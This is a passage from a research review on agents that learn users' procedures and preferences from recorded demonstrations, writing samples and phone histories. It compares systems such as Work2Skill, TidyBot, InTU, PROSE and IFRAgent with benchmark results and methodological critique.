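### Tests on the demonstrated tasks

*Work2Skill* collected 350 demonstrations, totaling about eight and a half hours. 64 come from MyPCBench, a benchmark of office and everyday tasks for a particular fictional user, and 286 come from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of general computer tasks. The average recording lasts one to two minutes. Reviewers discarded any that missed important steps or ended with the wrong result, so the collection is much cleaner than recordings of ordinary working days would be.

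Four models then attempted the same tasks, with and without skills they had written themselves. For comparison, they also received text that two earlier methods had produced from the same recordings. ShowUI-Aloha produced a plain list of actions, and Demo2Tutorial produced a written tutorial. The researchers removed the tutorial's pictures and some of ShowUI-Aloha's other output, so the test compares the texts and not the complete systems.

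On MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 fully completed 48.4% of the tasks with the skills, 37.5% with either of the other texts and 23.4% with no guidance. On the OSWorld tasks, it completed 78.7% with the skills, 76.2% with the tutorials and 71.0% without guidance. Skills helped least where the model already did well. Claude Opus 4.8 improved only from 78.0% to 79.4% on OSWorld.

The restaurant task illustrates where the extra successes came from. When given the list of actions or the tutorial, GPT-5.5 booked the right table but didn't finish looking at the alternatives or saving the favourites, and scored 55 out of 100. It scored 100 with the skill, which puts the final confirmation after the fallback steps and ends with a check of both the booking and the favourites. This order makes it harder for the model to stop early.

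### Tests with changed requirements

A skill is only useful if it also works for tasks that differ from the recording. The researchers therefore wrote a variant of each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, in the same application but with different requirements. For example, one task asks for an evening flight to New York next Friday with a seat on the left, and its variant asks for a morning flight to Philadelphia next Tuesday with a seat on the right. Some changes are larger, such as from preparing this year's tax return for review to looking up details of last year's return without changing anything. The models reused the old skills without seeing a new recording.

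| Model | Demonstrated tasks, no skill | Demonstrated tasks, skill | Variants, no skill | Variants, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

The skills raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 25 percentage points on the demonstrated tasks but only by 9.4 on the variants, mainly because it completed more of the variants without a skill (24, compared with 15 of the demonstrated tasks). With a skill, it did almost equally well on both, completing 31 of the demonstrated tasks and 30 of the variants.

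The variants may have been easier for GPT-5.5, or the 15 completed tasks may have been an unlucky result. There is some sign of bad luck, because Demo2Tutorial's text raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 24 but raised the average score, which gives partial credit, only from 74.7 to 75.3. Several tasks may have been so close to complete that a small difference decided whether they counted.

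So we can't use the two gains to work out what fraction of a skill's benefit carries over. The similar success rates with skills don't prove that all of it does, because if the variants really are easier, a skill that carried over perfectly should have led to more than 30 successes.

The average scores allow a better comparison because, without skills, GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the demonstrated tasks (74.7) as on the variants (73.5). The skills added 10.5 points on the demonstrated tasks and 8.3 on the variants. Across all four models, the average gains were 7.8 and 7.3 points. With only 64 tasks in each set, I would not read much into the difference, but most of the benefit seems to carry over to the variants. A more direct test would be to record a demonstration of each variant and see how much better the new skills work than the old ones.

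Each variant came with an instruction stating the new requirements, so the agent had to adapt a known procedure to a stated aim. That is easier than working out what a user would want in the new situation.

### Transfer between models and the value of the evidence

Skills also carry over between models, at least between the two that the researchers tested. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, completed 12.5% of the demonstrated MyPCBench tasks with its own skills and 14.1% with those written by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed 39.1% with the small model's skills and 48.4% with its own. But its average score with the small model's skills was 75.8, barely higher than the 74.7 it reached with none. So it is worth using a strong model to write the skill even if a cheaper one will carry it out, although a good skill doesn't make up for a weak agent.

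*Work2Skill* also tested how much each kind of evidence contributes, again with GPT-5.5. Removing any one of the still images, the interface labels or the keyboard and mouse log lowered the average score by 5.0 to 10.6 points. The score fell most without the still images, to about the level with no skill. This is surprising, since the agent could still get the same pictures from the video. Perhaps it didn't look at enough of them, since even with everything available, GPT-5.5 sampled the video only about twice per task.

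Removing the keyboard and mouse log lowered the success rate most, by 21.9 points. That version also lacked the image marks showing where the user clicked, so it isn't clear which mattered. A list of actions with interface labels and no pictures worked better than video alone, so the list seems the better choice if a recorder can save only one.

Letting the writer choose the order in which it went through the evidence also helped. When the researchers prescribed the order, the success rate was 6.3 points lower, although the process used fewer tokens.

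### Flat lists and subtasks

A recording can also guide an agent without first being turned into a skill. *UI-Mate* takes the agent through a demonstration one subtask at a time, showing it the goals of all the subtasks but the steps of only the current one. In one game-development example, 323 recorded actions become seven subtasks. The researchers found that showing the model the whole demonstration at once could make it lose its place and follow steps from later stages.

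They also trained the model not to trust demonstrations blindly. Some training examples came with a demonstration that only partly matched the screen or was unrelated to it. Most examples left out minor steps, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, so the model had to work these out from the screen. It is sensible to treat the advert in the lunch recording the same way, because the agent doesn't need an instruction to close adverts if it can deal with one when it appears.

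On 33 long office tasks, a demonstration raised the rate of full success from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 tasks from OSWorld, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%, but the researchers had chosen tasks that the model had failed without a demonstration, so the gain on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. The agent did worse on four of the 30 tasks when it had a demonstration. In one successful case, the demonstration helped by showing which object to change. Without it, the agent attached a bullet to a single copy of a game character instead of changing the template for all copies, which looks almost the same on the screen.

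All these demonstrations showed the same tasks that the agent then had to do, and many came from a stronger agent, not a person. The researchers have tried demonstrations of related tasks only in a pilot with ten tasks. A list of subtasks has no loops, so a recording that handles two customers doesn't fit a task with five. The demonstrations helped on balance once the researchers repeated the relevant part to match the number of items in the new task, but the results weren't stable. The "for each" loops in Task Model Induction could provide this repetition, but nobody has yet tested the combination.

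Xing and colleagues compared flat and hierarchical formats more directly, using the same actions in each. For a task that makes a slide title bold and sets its size to 36 points, the flat version is a numbered list of seven actions. The hierarchical version groups them into three subgoals (select the title, make it bold, set the size) and states what must be true before and after each one. It also replaces the number 36 with a parameter. They report that hierarchical structure works better than flat logs, but the formats differ in more than their grouping. They also include a flat list that labels each step by type, which helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the subgoals. The effects of the parameter and the stated conditions are harder to isolate.

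In Li and colleagues' graph, subtasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. The user can rearrange the graph or rewrite the instructions for any subtask. In their study, each of the 12 participants did three web tasks, one with ALLOY, one by writing prompts and one by building a workflow by hand. The first attempt was satisfactory in 9 of 12 cases with ALLOY, 7 with prompts and 10 with hand-built workflows.

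ALLOY's lead over prompts came entirely from one task, writing social media posts, where all four participants succeeded with ALLOY and only one of four did with prompts. On the other two tasks, planning a trip and collecting news, participants succeeded slightly more often with prompts (six of eight) than with ALLOY (five of eight). This would fit the idea that demonstrations are most useful for matters of taste, but the groups are far too small to establish it. For these two harder tasks, participants still preferred ALLOY and rated the overall experience 6.1 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for prompts.

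Phones add another difficulty because their apps vary so much that agents keep meeting unusual tasks. In *LearnAct*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations to help agents with such tasks and built a benchmark for this, LearnGUI. Their system outperformed existing methods on recorded tasks and on live phones.

### Recording tools for users

AI companies now offer this kind of recording to their customers. *Work2Skill* names OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill, which both appeared in mid-2026, as user-facing tools that follow the same approach. Anthropic documents its feature as a way to create a custom skill, so the recording produces the same kind of file that a user could write by hand.

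The desktop app that accompanies *UI-Mate* shows how the stages fit together in a finished tool. The user records a task on a Mac, and the app saves the video and the raw input. A vision-language model describes each action from two frames, one from the moment of the action and one from afterwards, and the app groups the actions into named subtasks. The user can correct the result, and the app stores the corrections separately so that the user's edits and the model's output don't overwrite each other. During a run, the user can pause the agent or send it a message.

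The app keeps finished workflows in a personal library, and the user chooses one for each task. With skills, the agent normally has to recognise from a short description that a saved procedure applies. Work2Skill did not test this step, because it gave the agent the matching skill every time. An agent with separate skills for the user's own lunch and the team's lunch would also have to pick the right one.

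## Stating the inferred preference in words

A skill can describe how to order lunch without including why the user chose one restaurant over another. An agent can write that reason down separately, as a sentence such as "prefers nearby restaurants", and then plan from the sentence instead of the recording. Researchers have tried this two-stage method on household tasks and writing.

### Rules for tidying up

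People disagree about where things belong at home, so a tidying robot has to learn its owner's system. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), the owner types in a few examples. A yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. A language model summarises the examples as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The model then gets only the rule and a list of new objects, and it puts navy socks in the closet.

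Without the rule, the same model put the navy socks in the drawer, presumably because the white socks had gone there. This owner sorts by colour, although many people keep all their socks together.

The researchers tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put objects. The model received two examples for each place and then had to sort two new objects per place.

| Basis for sorting new objects | Correct |
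|---|---|
| Common sense, no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, no rule | 78.5% |
| Place of the most similar example | 83.7% |
| Rule written by the model | 91.2% |
| Rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Random guessing would get roughly 30%, so common sense answers only a small part of the question. The model's rules were worse than a person's mainly because some just listed the example objects, which doesn't help with new ones, and others merged places, such as "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". Older models listed objects more often. One sorted 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones.

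A real robot put away 85.0% of the objects in eight test rooms. When it failed, it was because it could not find, recognise or grasp an object, never because of a bad rule. The rules also made recognition easier. The robot's image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the rule's few categories, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the room.

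The robot had an easier task with these owners than the agent has with our lunch user. The owners typed their examples, so there was no incidental behaviour to remove, and the researchers had built the scenarios around sorting criteria that fit into a sentence. Real preferences can be looser. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a dataset in which many objects have several acceptable places, and a method that records all of them. A rule with one place per category would overstate how strict these preferences are.

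### Planning from three recordings

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, started from recordings instead of typed examples. Their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, contains 290 preferences in three groups:

- 75 concern how to carry out a single action, such as how thickly to slice something.
- 135 concern where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. I will call these placement preferences.
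- 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it.

Each test case has three unlabeled demonstrations from a simulated home. The demonstrations contain several regularities, and the new instruction determines which one matters. In one case, the simulated user takes oranges, apples and strawberries to the bed, a DVD and a pen to the table, and a textbook to the bookshelf. The new scene has grapes, a banana and a pencil. The preference being tested is "put fruit on the bed", which no agent would guess from common sense. One older model, Llama 3, put both the fruit and the pencil on the bed.

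The researchers' method, InTU, has two steps:

1. preference = the *S* that maximises P(*S* | demonstrations, instruction, scene)
2. plan = the *A* that maximises P(*A* | instruction, *S*, scene)

The second step omits the demonstrations, so the planner's only information about the user is the stated preference. To find out where errors arise, the researchers compared the model's plans when it worked directly from the demonstrations, from a preference it had stated itself, and from the true preference.

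They measured errors by *edit distance*, the smallest number of actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Suppose the correct plan is "wash the apple, cut the apple, put it on the table", and the model's plan is "cut the apple, put it on the counter". One must insert "wash the apple" and replace "put it on the counter" with "put it on the table", so the distance is 2.

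The table shows results from the study's 2026 version. GPT-5.5 worked from text logs of the demonstrations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video.

| | GPT-5.5, placement | GPT-5.5, ordering | Gemini, placement | Gemini, ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan directly | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| State the preference, then plan | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Plan from the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |
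| Average length of the correct plan | 15.8 | 35.9 | 15.8 | 35.9 |

Stating the preference first cut errors by roughly half or more, but this requires a capable model. EILEV, a small model for first-person video, scored 12.88 on placement when it planned directly and 12.89 when it stated the preference first. Even when given the true preference, it only improved to 11.18.

Edit distance weights every action equally. For a lunch order, choosing the wrong restaurant would count as one replacement, the same as one unnecessary tap. It also exaggerates mistakes in sequence. If an agent does two ten-action tasks in the wrong order, it has made one wrong decision, but correcting it can take 20 edits. So these numbers are good for comparing the three conditions, but they don't measure how often a user would be happy with the result.

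### Where the improvement comes from

Xu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly at working out the preference, not at planning. This is clearly right for placement, where giving GPT-5.5 the true preference removed 98% of its error. For ordering, it removed only 55%, so planning is still a large part of the problem there.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from putting the preference into words. The prompt for InTU's first step lists all possible preferences, and the model states one by choosing from the list. The prompt for planning directly does not mention preferences, so the two-stage method has extra information. An agent that watches someone order lunch has no list with "nearest" and "cheapest" on it and has to come up with both possibilities itself.

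The researchers also asked the model to work out the preference without writing it down and output only the plan. For Gemini, this produced most of the improvement. Its placement error fell from 8.72 to 4.56, and stating the preference lowered it only a little further, to 4.28. Its ordering error fell from 24.51 to 15.73 without a stated preference and to about 12 with one. Llama 3 did slightly worse on placement when it stated the preference (9.67) than when it didn't (9.24).

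So the main benefit seems to come from having the model infer what the user prefers. Writing the preference down helps further with long plans, where a model can otherwise lose track. For example, Gemini often left out a brief washing step when it planned directly, even though the demonstrations showed the user washing fruit before cutting it. The comparison still can't show whether words are necessary, because models like Gemini reason in text before they answer, and Gemini may well have put the preference into words in that reasoning.

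### How much common sense explains

A model that names the right preference may have learned it from the user's demonstrations or guessed what most people would want. To check this, the researchers withheld the demonstrations and gave the model only the instruction and the scene.

| Correctly named preferences | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 92.5% | 82.0% |
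| GPT-5.5, ordering | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini, placement | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini, ordering | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored 82% on placement without demonstrations, so the instruction and the scene must usually reveal the user's preference, unless the marking was too lenient. If half of all users kept eggs in the fridge and half in the pantry, and nothing in the instruction or the scene showed which kind of user this was, no model could be right more than half the time. Most placement preferences in this benchmark are apparently conventional or easy to guess from the objects in the room, though "put fruit on the bed" is an exception.

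The demonstrations raised the score by 10.5 points. If they never turned a correct guess into a wrong one, they corrected about 58% of the cases in which common sense failed, which are the cases that matter for personalisation. A placement score of 92% could come from a model that handles conventional users almost perfectly and gets two in five of the unusual ones wrong.

Ordering is a much better test, because a model can't easily guess from common sense whether someone tidies up before or after eating. Demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's ordering score by 59 points, so the model must have learned a great deal from them. The study's overall figure, a fall from 85% to 50% without demonstrations, averages these two very different results.

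Without demonstrations, Gemini named only 32% of placement preferences. It is unlikely to have much less common sense than GPT-5.5, so the difference in their scores probably comes from how they received the scene. GPT-5.5 got a written description that named every object, while Gemini had to recognise the objects in images.

In *TidyBot*, by contrast, fewer than half of the placements based on common sense were right, so the examples mattered much more. One study counts objects and the other counts named preferences, but a benchmark in which users disagree more is clearly a harder test of whether an agent learns from the user.

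### New rooms

A preference should still apply when the user moves house, so Xu and colleagues compared tests in the same room as the demonstrations with tests in a different room with different objects. The table shows how often each model named the right preference.

| Model | Input | Placement, same room | Placement, new room | Ordering, same room | Ordering, new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
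| GPT-5.5 | Text | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 95.2% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 65.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 52.1% |
| EILEV | Video | 46.9% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 32.7% |

Gemini lost 16 points on ordering in a new room, and the two text models lost 9 to 10. The researchers take this as evidence that a preference in words carries over to new rooms, while imitation remains tied to the old one. But every model in this comparison stated the preference in words, including those given video. The models differed in their input. A text log already leaves out the wallpaper and the camera angle, because the simulator that generated it had the identity of every object.

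Even the difference between text and video isn't consistent. Gemini lost no more than the text models on placement, and EILEV lost only 5 points on ordering, although it started from a lower score. To test whether stating the preference helps, one would have to give the same model the same video, have it plan both directly and from a stated preference, and compare how much each method's score drops in a new room.

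A stated preference plausibly transfers well once the model has found the right one, since "wash fruit before cutting it" applies in any kitchen. The difficult part is extracting the preference from video. Tests on text logs also make the models look better than they would with real users, because a rule-based planner produced all the demonstrations by following a preference from the researchers' list. The simulated users therefore made no mistakes, were never interrupted and never changed their minds.

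### Preferences inferred from writing

Studies of writing compare stated preferences with raw examples more directly. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PROSE. A model attempts a task that the user has already done, compares its text with the user's and revises a written description of the user's preferences. It then tries again with the new description, up to five times. PROSE resembles TICL, the method by Cho and colleagues, but keeps the description instead of the failed attempts.

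PROSE then splits the description into parts such as "use emojis" and checks each part against the user's earlier texts. It drops parts that those texts don't support, which should remove details that were particular to one example. This improved the results by less than two percentage points, partly because the dropped parts had rarely done harm.

GPT-4o played the users and judged how well new texts followed their preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2. Averaged over four models, texts scored 1.07 with the description, 1.37 with the user's examples and 1.49 with both. The scores were −1.00 with neither and 1.83 with the true preferences. So the examples worked better than the description, the opposite of the result in *TidyBot*.

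The kind of preference probably explains much of this. A rule about light and dark clothes fits in one sentence, but a writing style doesn't. Examples worked best for structure, such as writing in tweet form, where the models' descriptions were often partial rules about hashtags and emojis. Descriptions worked best for tone, such as being sharply critical. The strength of the model matters too, since GPT-4o did about as well with descriptions (1.35) as with examples (1.32). *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that even when given a few samples, language models still struggle to imitate ordinary people's writing.

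An obvious improvement to InTU is to let the planner see the demonstrations as well as the stated preference. When 16 people compared texts written with both to texts written with demonstrations alone, they preferred the texts written with both 69.4% of the time.

An agent can also learn from a user's edits to its drafts. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o keep a running list of preferences inferred from edits to its summaries. With simulated users, a single edit noticeably improved the next summary. With 30 real people, they found no convincing benefit. Summaries did improve for the eight people whose preferences the model wrote down, but these people mostly just deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspected they were tired.

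Simulated users had more extreme and more consistent styles than real ones, which made them easier to learn from. This is a reason for caution about both PROSE and InTU. A planner that never deviates from its preference is even more consistent than GPT-4o simulating a writer.

### What a sentence leaves out

A preference stated in words can easily leave out amounts. In Gröner and Chiou's study, GPT-4o correctly wrote that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't include by how much, and its later summaries were no shorter. "Cuts summaries to about half" would have been more useful. For physical tasks, the agent would first have to measure the amount, such as how thick the slices are or how long the user lets the tea steep. Xu and colleagues included 75 preferences about such details in their benchmark but left them out of the main experiments, so their results don't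 show whether stating these preferences helps.

A written summary can also lose a user's unusual preferences. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) compared two ways of shortening a long chat history to about 5% of its length: having a language model summarize it, and selecting some of the user's own sentences. Overall, the two worked about equally well. For preferences that fit the stereotype of such a user, both models tested were right 67% of the time when answering questions from the summary, compared with 53% and 57% from the selected sentences. For preferences that went against the stereotype, they were right only 37% and 33% of the time from the summary, compared with 50% for both from the selected sentences.

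In one case, a user had mentioned preferring modern skincare to traditional remedies, but the summary was mostly about the user's interest in art and left this out. With only 30 questions of each type, the percentages are rough, but they fit the pattern in the placement results. When there is little evidence about a person, a model's description of them may drift towards what is typical.

The summariser in that study had no access to the question. InTU is less prone to this problem because it generates its statement of the preference only after receiving the new instruction, but this means a user can't check the preference in advance.

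Putting things into words can even interfere with tasks that people do intuitively. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes tasks that both people and language models do worse when they reason verbally, including recognising faces and learning categories with exceptions. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a large replication of the best-known face experiment found that the effect on people was close to its original size with the original timing, but much weaker when they described the face immediately after the video. The problem with exceptions is more relevant to a lunch agent. If a user picks the nearest restaurant except when it is raining, a sentence stating that preference may omit the rain.

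A single sentence also hides how uncertain the agent is. If the recordings make "nearest" 51% probable and "cheapest" 49%, InTU would pass only "nearest" to its planner and treat it as certain. It would then overlook a restaurant that is fairly near and fairly cheap. SMARTedit avoided this by letting all the surviving programs vote on the next action. A written preference can also preserve the uncertainty if it reads "chose a restaurant that was both nearest and cheapest, reason unknown". This would also make it clear what to ask the user.

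Stating a preference in words lets the user read and correct it, which may outweigh some of these losses. Nobody can tell from a model's weights that it has learned a preference for short distances when the user wanted cheap food. Methods like those in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) have this problem because they train the model on a user's corrections without producing a description. In *Promptile* (2026), by contrast, users can accept, reject or rewrite stored preferences, and the system prioritizes the rewritten versions in similar situations.

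A description also takes up little space in the prompt, and a model other than the one that wrote it can use it. PROSE's descriptions took up about a tenth as much space as the examples did. *POPI* (2025) uses one model to summarize a user's preferences and another to act on the summary.

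## Applying a user's habits to vague requests

"Order lunch" is an *underspecified instruction*, a request that leaves out choices that different users would make differently. It doesn't specify a restaurant, dish or payment card. An agent that has stored the user's procedure and preferences can add these details before passing the request to the model that operates the phone. Wu and colleagues built a phone system called IFRAgent that works this way, and collected the MobileIAR dataset to test it.

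### From "order lunch" to a complete request

IFRAgent uses demonstrations, each made up of a request and screenshots of the user carrying it out. GPT-4o writes down the steps in each demonstration, and IFRAgent stores them with a numerical summary of the request so that it can later compare requests by meaning. GPT-4o also looks for habits in each demonstration and adds them to a single file about the user. Wu and colleagues' example entries include "The user prefers spicy food" and "The user prefers nearby restaurants when ordering".

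A new request then goes through four stages:

1. IFRAgent looks up the most similar earlier request. If the similarity is below a threshold, it retrieves nothing.
2. A small model, Qwen3-4B, writes steps for the new request, using the earlier request and its steps as an example.
3. A second copy of Qwen3-4B, which Wu and colleagues trained for rewriting, gets the request, the new steps and the habit file. It rewrites the request and the steps to suit the user.
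4. The phone agent gets the rewritten request, the rewritten steps and the current screenshot, and chooses an action.

Suppose the user has recorded the two lunch orders and now types "get me some lunch". IFRAgent retrieves "order lunch", and the second stage produces steps such as opening the delivery app, choosing a restaurant, adding a dish and paying. If the habit file includes nearby restaurants, the third stage might turn the request into "order lunch from the nearest restaurant, without cutlery, and pay with the company card". The step "choose a restaurant" might become "sort by distance and choose the first".

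A wrong habit would come from the step where GPT-4o writes the habit file. The recordings can't show whether the user wanted the nearest restaurant or the cheapest, but GPT-4o could easily write "prefers nearby restaurants" anyway. Once the user's request is rewritten to include this guess, the guess looks like something the user asked for. The phone agent sees neither the recordings nor the habit file, so it can't tell that the evidence was ambiguous.

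Later recordings may not fix the mistake, because IFRAgent's update formula only adds entries to the file. If the user later chooses a cheaper restaurant over the nearest one, the file could end up with two conflicting habits, which a small model would have to reconcile. A wrong habit can also affect more requests than a wrong step, because IFRAgent reuses steps only for similar requests but gives the rewriter the habit file every time. For example, "prefers nearby restaurants" might affect a booking for an anniversary dinner.

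The rewriter's training does not protect against this either. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce GPT-4o's rewrites of requests, without checking those rewrites against what the users did.

### The user's own action and other acceptable actions

For MobileIAR, nine people recorded 945 requests on their own phones. The researchers encouraged them to choose methods that showed their preferences, so their habits are probably easier to spot than they would be in ordinary phone use. For each step, groups of three annotators then listed all the actions that could have helped fulfil the request.

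The full dataset has 4,194 instructions covering 16 apps and 40 users, 31 of them synthetic and based on these nine people. Three annotators checked 15 of the synthetic users and rated the consistency of their behaviour 4.3 out of 5 on average.

Each step gets two scores. The *step success rate* counts an action as correct if it matches any action on the annotators' list. The *intention alignment rate* counts it only if it matches what the user did. If either of two delivery apps would work and the user opened the second, an agent that opens the first is correct on step success but not on intention alignment.

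The table shows results for six of the ten agents that Wu and colleagues tested, with English-speaking users.

| Agent | Any acceptable action, alone | Any acceptable action, with IFRAgent | User's own action, alone | User's own action, with IFRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-owl-7B | 43.3% | 53.9% | 38.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4% | 51.8% | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.2% | 44.8% | 34.2% | 43.6% |
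| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 39.8% | 47.7% | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o with a text reader | 36.9% | 44.5% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.9% | 32.3% | 9.0% | 30.7% |

IFRAgent raised the alignment rate by an average of 9.88 percentage points across all ten agents and both languages. Without one weak model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average gain is about 8.5 points.

The alignment rate reflects general competence as well as personalisation. Many steps leave the user little choice. For example, anyone ordering lunch will tap "Pay" once their basket is full. An agent that gets better at using phones will therefore match the user more often, even if it learns nothing about them. IFRAgent also raised the success rate by 8.26 points, so much of the gain in alignment may come from general competence.

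We can separate the two by looking at what share of an agent's acceptable actions matched the user's own. For GPT-4o, this share rose only from about 83% to 87% with English-speaking users, but from 84% to 94% with Chinese-speaking users. The larger increase is good evidence that the agent learned something about individual users.

### What the demonstrations contribute

Wu and colleagues removed parts of IFRAgent to see which ones mattered, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the phone agent. The rewriter alone helped only slightly, and the step extractor alone also did worse than the full system. A model this weak needs guidance on how to use the app before it can benefit from information about what the user likes. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model from the same family, had less room to improve its success rate, but its alignment rate still rose noticeably.

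They also compared IFRAgent with LearnAct, an earlier phone system that learns from demonstrations, and with giving the agent a list of steps from one of the user's demonstrations. The table shows the alignment rates.

| Agent | Alone | LearnAct | List of steps | IFRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 36.6% | 43.7% | 41.9% | 46.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 35.1% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 46.4% |
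| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.8% | 20.8% | 22.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o with a text reader | 30.8% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 41.5% |

IFRAgent did best with every agent, but its lead over the plain list of steps was only 1.4 points with GPT-4o, compared with 12 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A capable model can apparently infer much of what the user prefers from the steps alone. GPT-4o is now old, so a separate habit file may add even less for current models, at least when a closely matching demonstration is available.

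Retrieving one earlier request helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B a lot, but a second and third added little and sometimes brought in irrelevant details. The experiment varied only how many examples the step extractor received. The habit file could still draw on all of the user's demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that one demonstration is enough to learn a user's habits.

### When alignment exceeds success

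In the first table, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro matched the user's own action more often than it matched any acceptable action, both alone (40.6% against 39.8%) and with IFRAgent (48.0% against 47.7%). So did Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LearnAct (20.8% against 20.6%). The list of acceptable actions must therefore sometimes omit the user's own action.

The annotators wrote their lists from scratch, so they could leave out something the user did. They may have overlooked a good route through the app, or they may have been right to omit a slip or detour. In the second case, the alignment rate rewards an agent for copying incidental behaviour, because it treats everything the user did as intended.

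If the scoring is correct, at least 0.8% of the steps have this problem. The share could be higher, because a larger gap between an agent's two scores would hide it. A scoring error is also possible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose an acceptable action in 15.9% of steps but an acceptable *type* of action, such as a tap or a swipe, in only 14.1%. That makes no sense either, because any acceptable action must be of an acceptable type. These problems don't cast doubt on the large gains, but differences of about a point don't mean much.

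### Two months of records

A few recordings contain little of the repetition that reveals a habit. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses about 20,000 records from 91 Android users over two months, or roughly 200 per user. The first 80% of each user's records serve as history, and the test cases come from the rest.

To build their benchmark, AndroidIntent, they compared each later request with the ten most similar earlier ones. They calculated a score from how close the requests were in meaning and how consistent the time of day and the situation were. The scores fell into three overlapping clusters:

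- A *moment* intent has little precedent, so the user has to spell it out.
- A *preference* intent has recurred often enough that the agent can fill in the details of a short request.
- A *routine* intent recurs so regularly at certain times and in certain situations that the agent could suggest it without a request.

Annotators checked the candidates and, for each preference, chose the vague wording the user would most likely have used. This left 775 preferences and 215 routines. Some users had no clear routines.

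The method counts repetitions, so it can't distinguish a choice the user cares about from a habit they don't care about. It also can't determine whether a user keeps choosing the same restaurant because it is near or because it is cheap, unless the records include days when the nearest restaurant was not the cheapest.

Vague requests had little effect on whether agents chose the right type of action, but they often led agents to the wrong app or item. GPT-5.1 matched the type of the user's action in 51.2% of steps with full instructions and 49.3% with vague ones. Its score for exact actions fell from 26.4% to 20.3%, and a version that gives early steps more weight fell from 52.3% to 22.9%. These figures understate the agents' abilities because the test accepts only what the user did.

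Lyu and colleagues' system, HIM-Agent, groups a user's similar records and updates the groups daily. When a vague request arrives, the agent gets the most typical request and actions from the matching group. This raised the weighted score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.6% to 42.3%, recovering about 60% of what the model lost when the instructions became vague. Retrieving similar records without grouping them raised the score only to 35.4%. Comparing users' actions as well as their requests helped, since HIM-Agent scored only 37.3% when it grouped records by wording alone.

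HIM-Agent is of little use to someone who has made only two recordings, a weakness Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. The definition of a personalised phone agent in *PSPA-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to carry out the current request and learn from it to improve on later ones.

However, an agent may not need all of a long history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) gave agents up to 3,051 past events from the phone of one invented user. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B correctly inferred 63% of the details that could be determined from the history, compared with 35% without any history. Giving it the full history did not improve the result further. A long record seems to be useful mainly because it is more likely to contain the few dozen relevant events.

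Sometimes the missing detail is a single fact rather than a habit. To carry out "modify the meeting time", an agent has to know which meeting the user means. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 118 such vague requests. GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% of them without the user's history and 73.7% with a memory organised by app. One recording can be enough if it contains the missing fact, but no number of recordings without it will help.

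### Several details at once, and habits that mislead

Even when each habit is clear, an agent has to get all the relevant ones right to carry out a vague request. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the test request "order lunch for me today", for which the agent has to work out which app, food, price range and payment method the user would choose. If it gets each of the four right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole order right only about 41% of the time.

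Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 44.2% of the tasks that depended on the user's preferences, although its average score with partial credit was nearly 80%. When given explicit instructions, it completed 94.4% of the easy tasks and 70.8% of the hard ones.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, performed 91.6% of the required operations in *iPrefBench* but completed only 47.7% of the tasks entirely correctly. Of the details that the history could settle, it got 76.3% right, and it did worse on those that only the user could supply. Experts had revised the history wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, as they would have done with the two lunch orders, so even the 76.3% is for fairly clear cases.

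Ning and colleagues also included 34 tasks in which following the habit would be a mistake:
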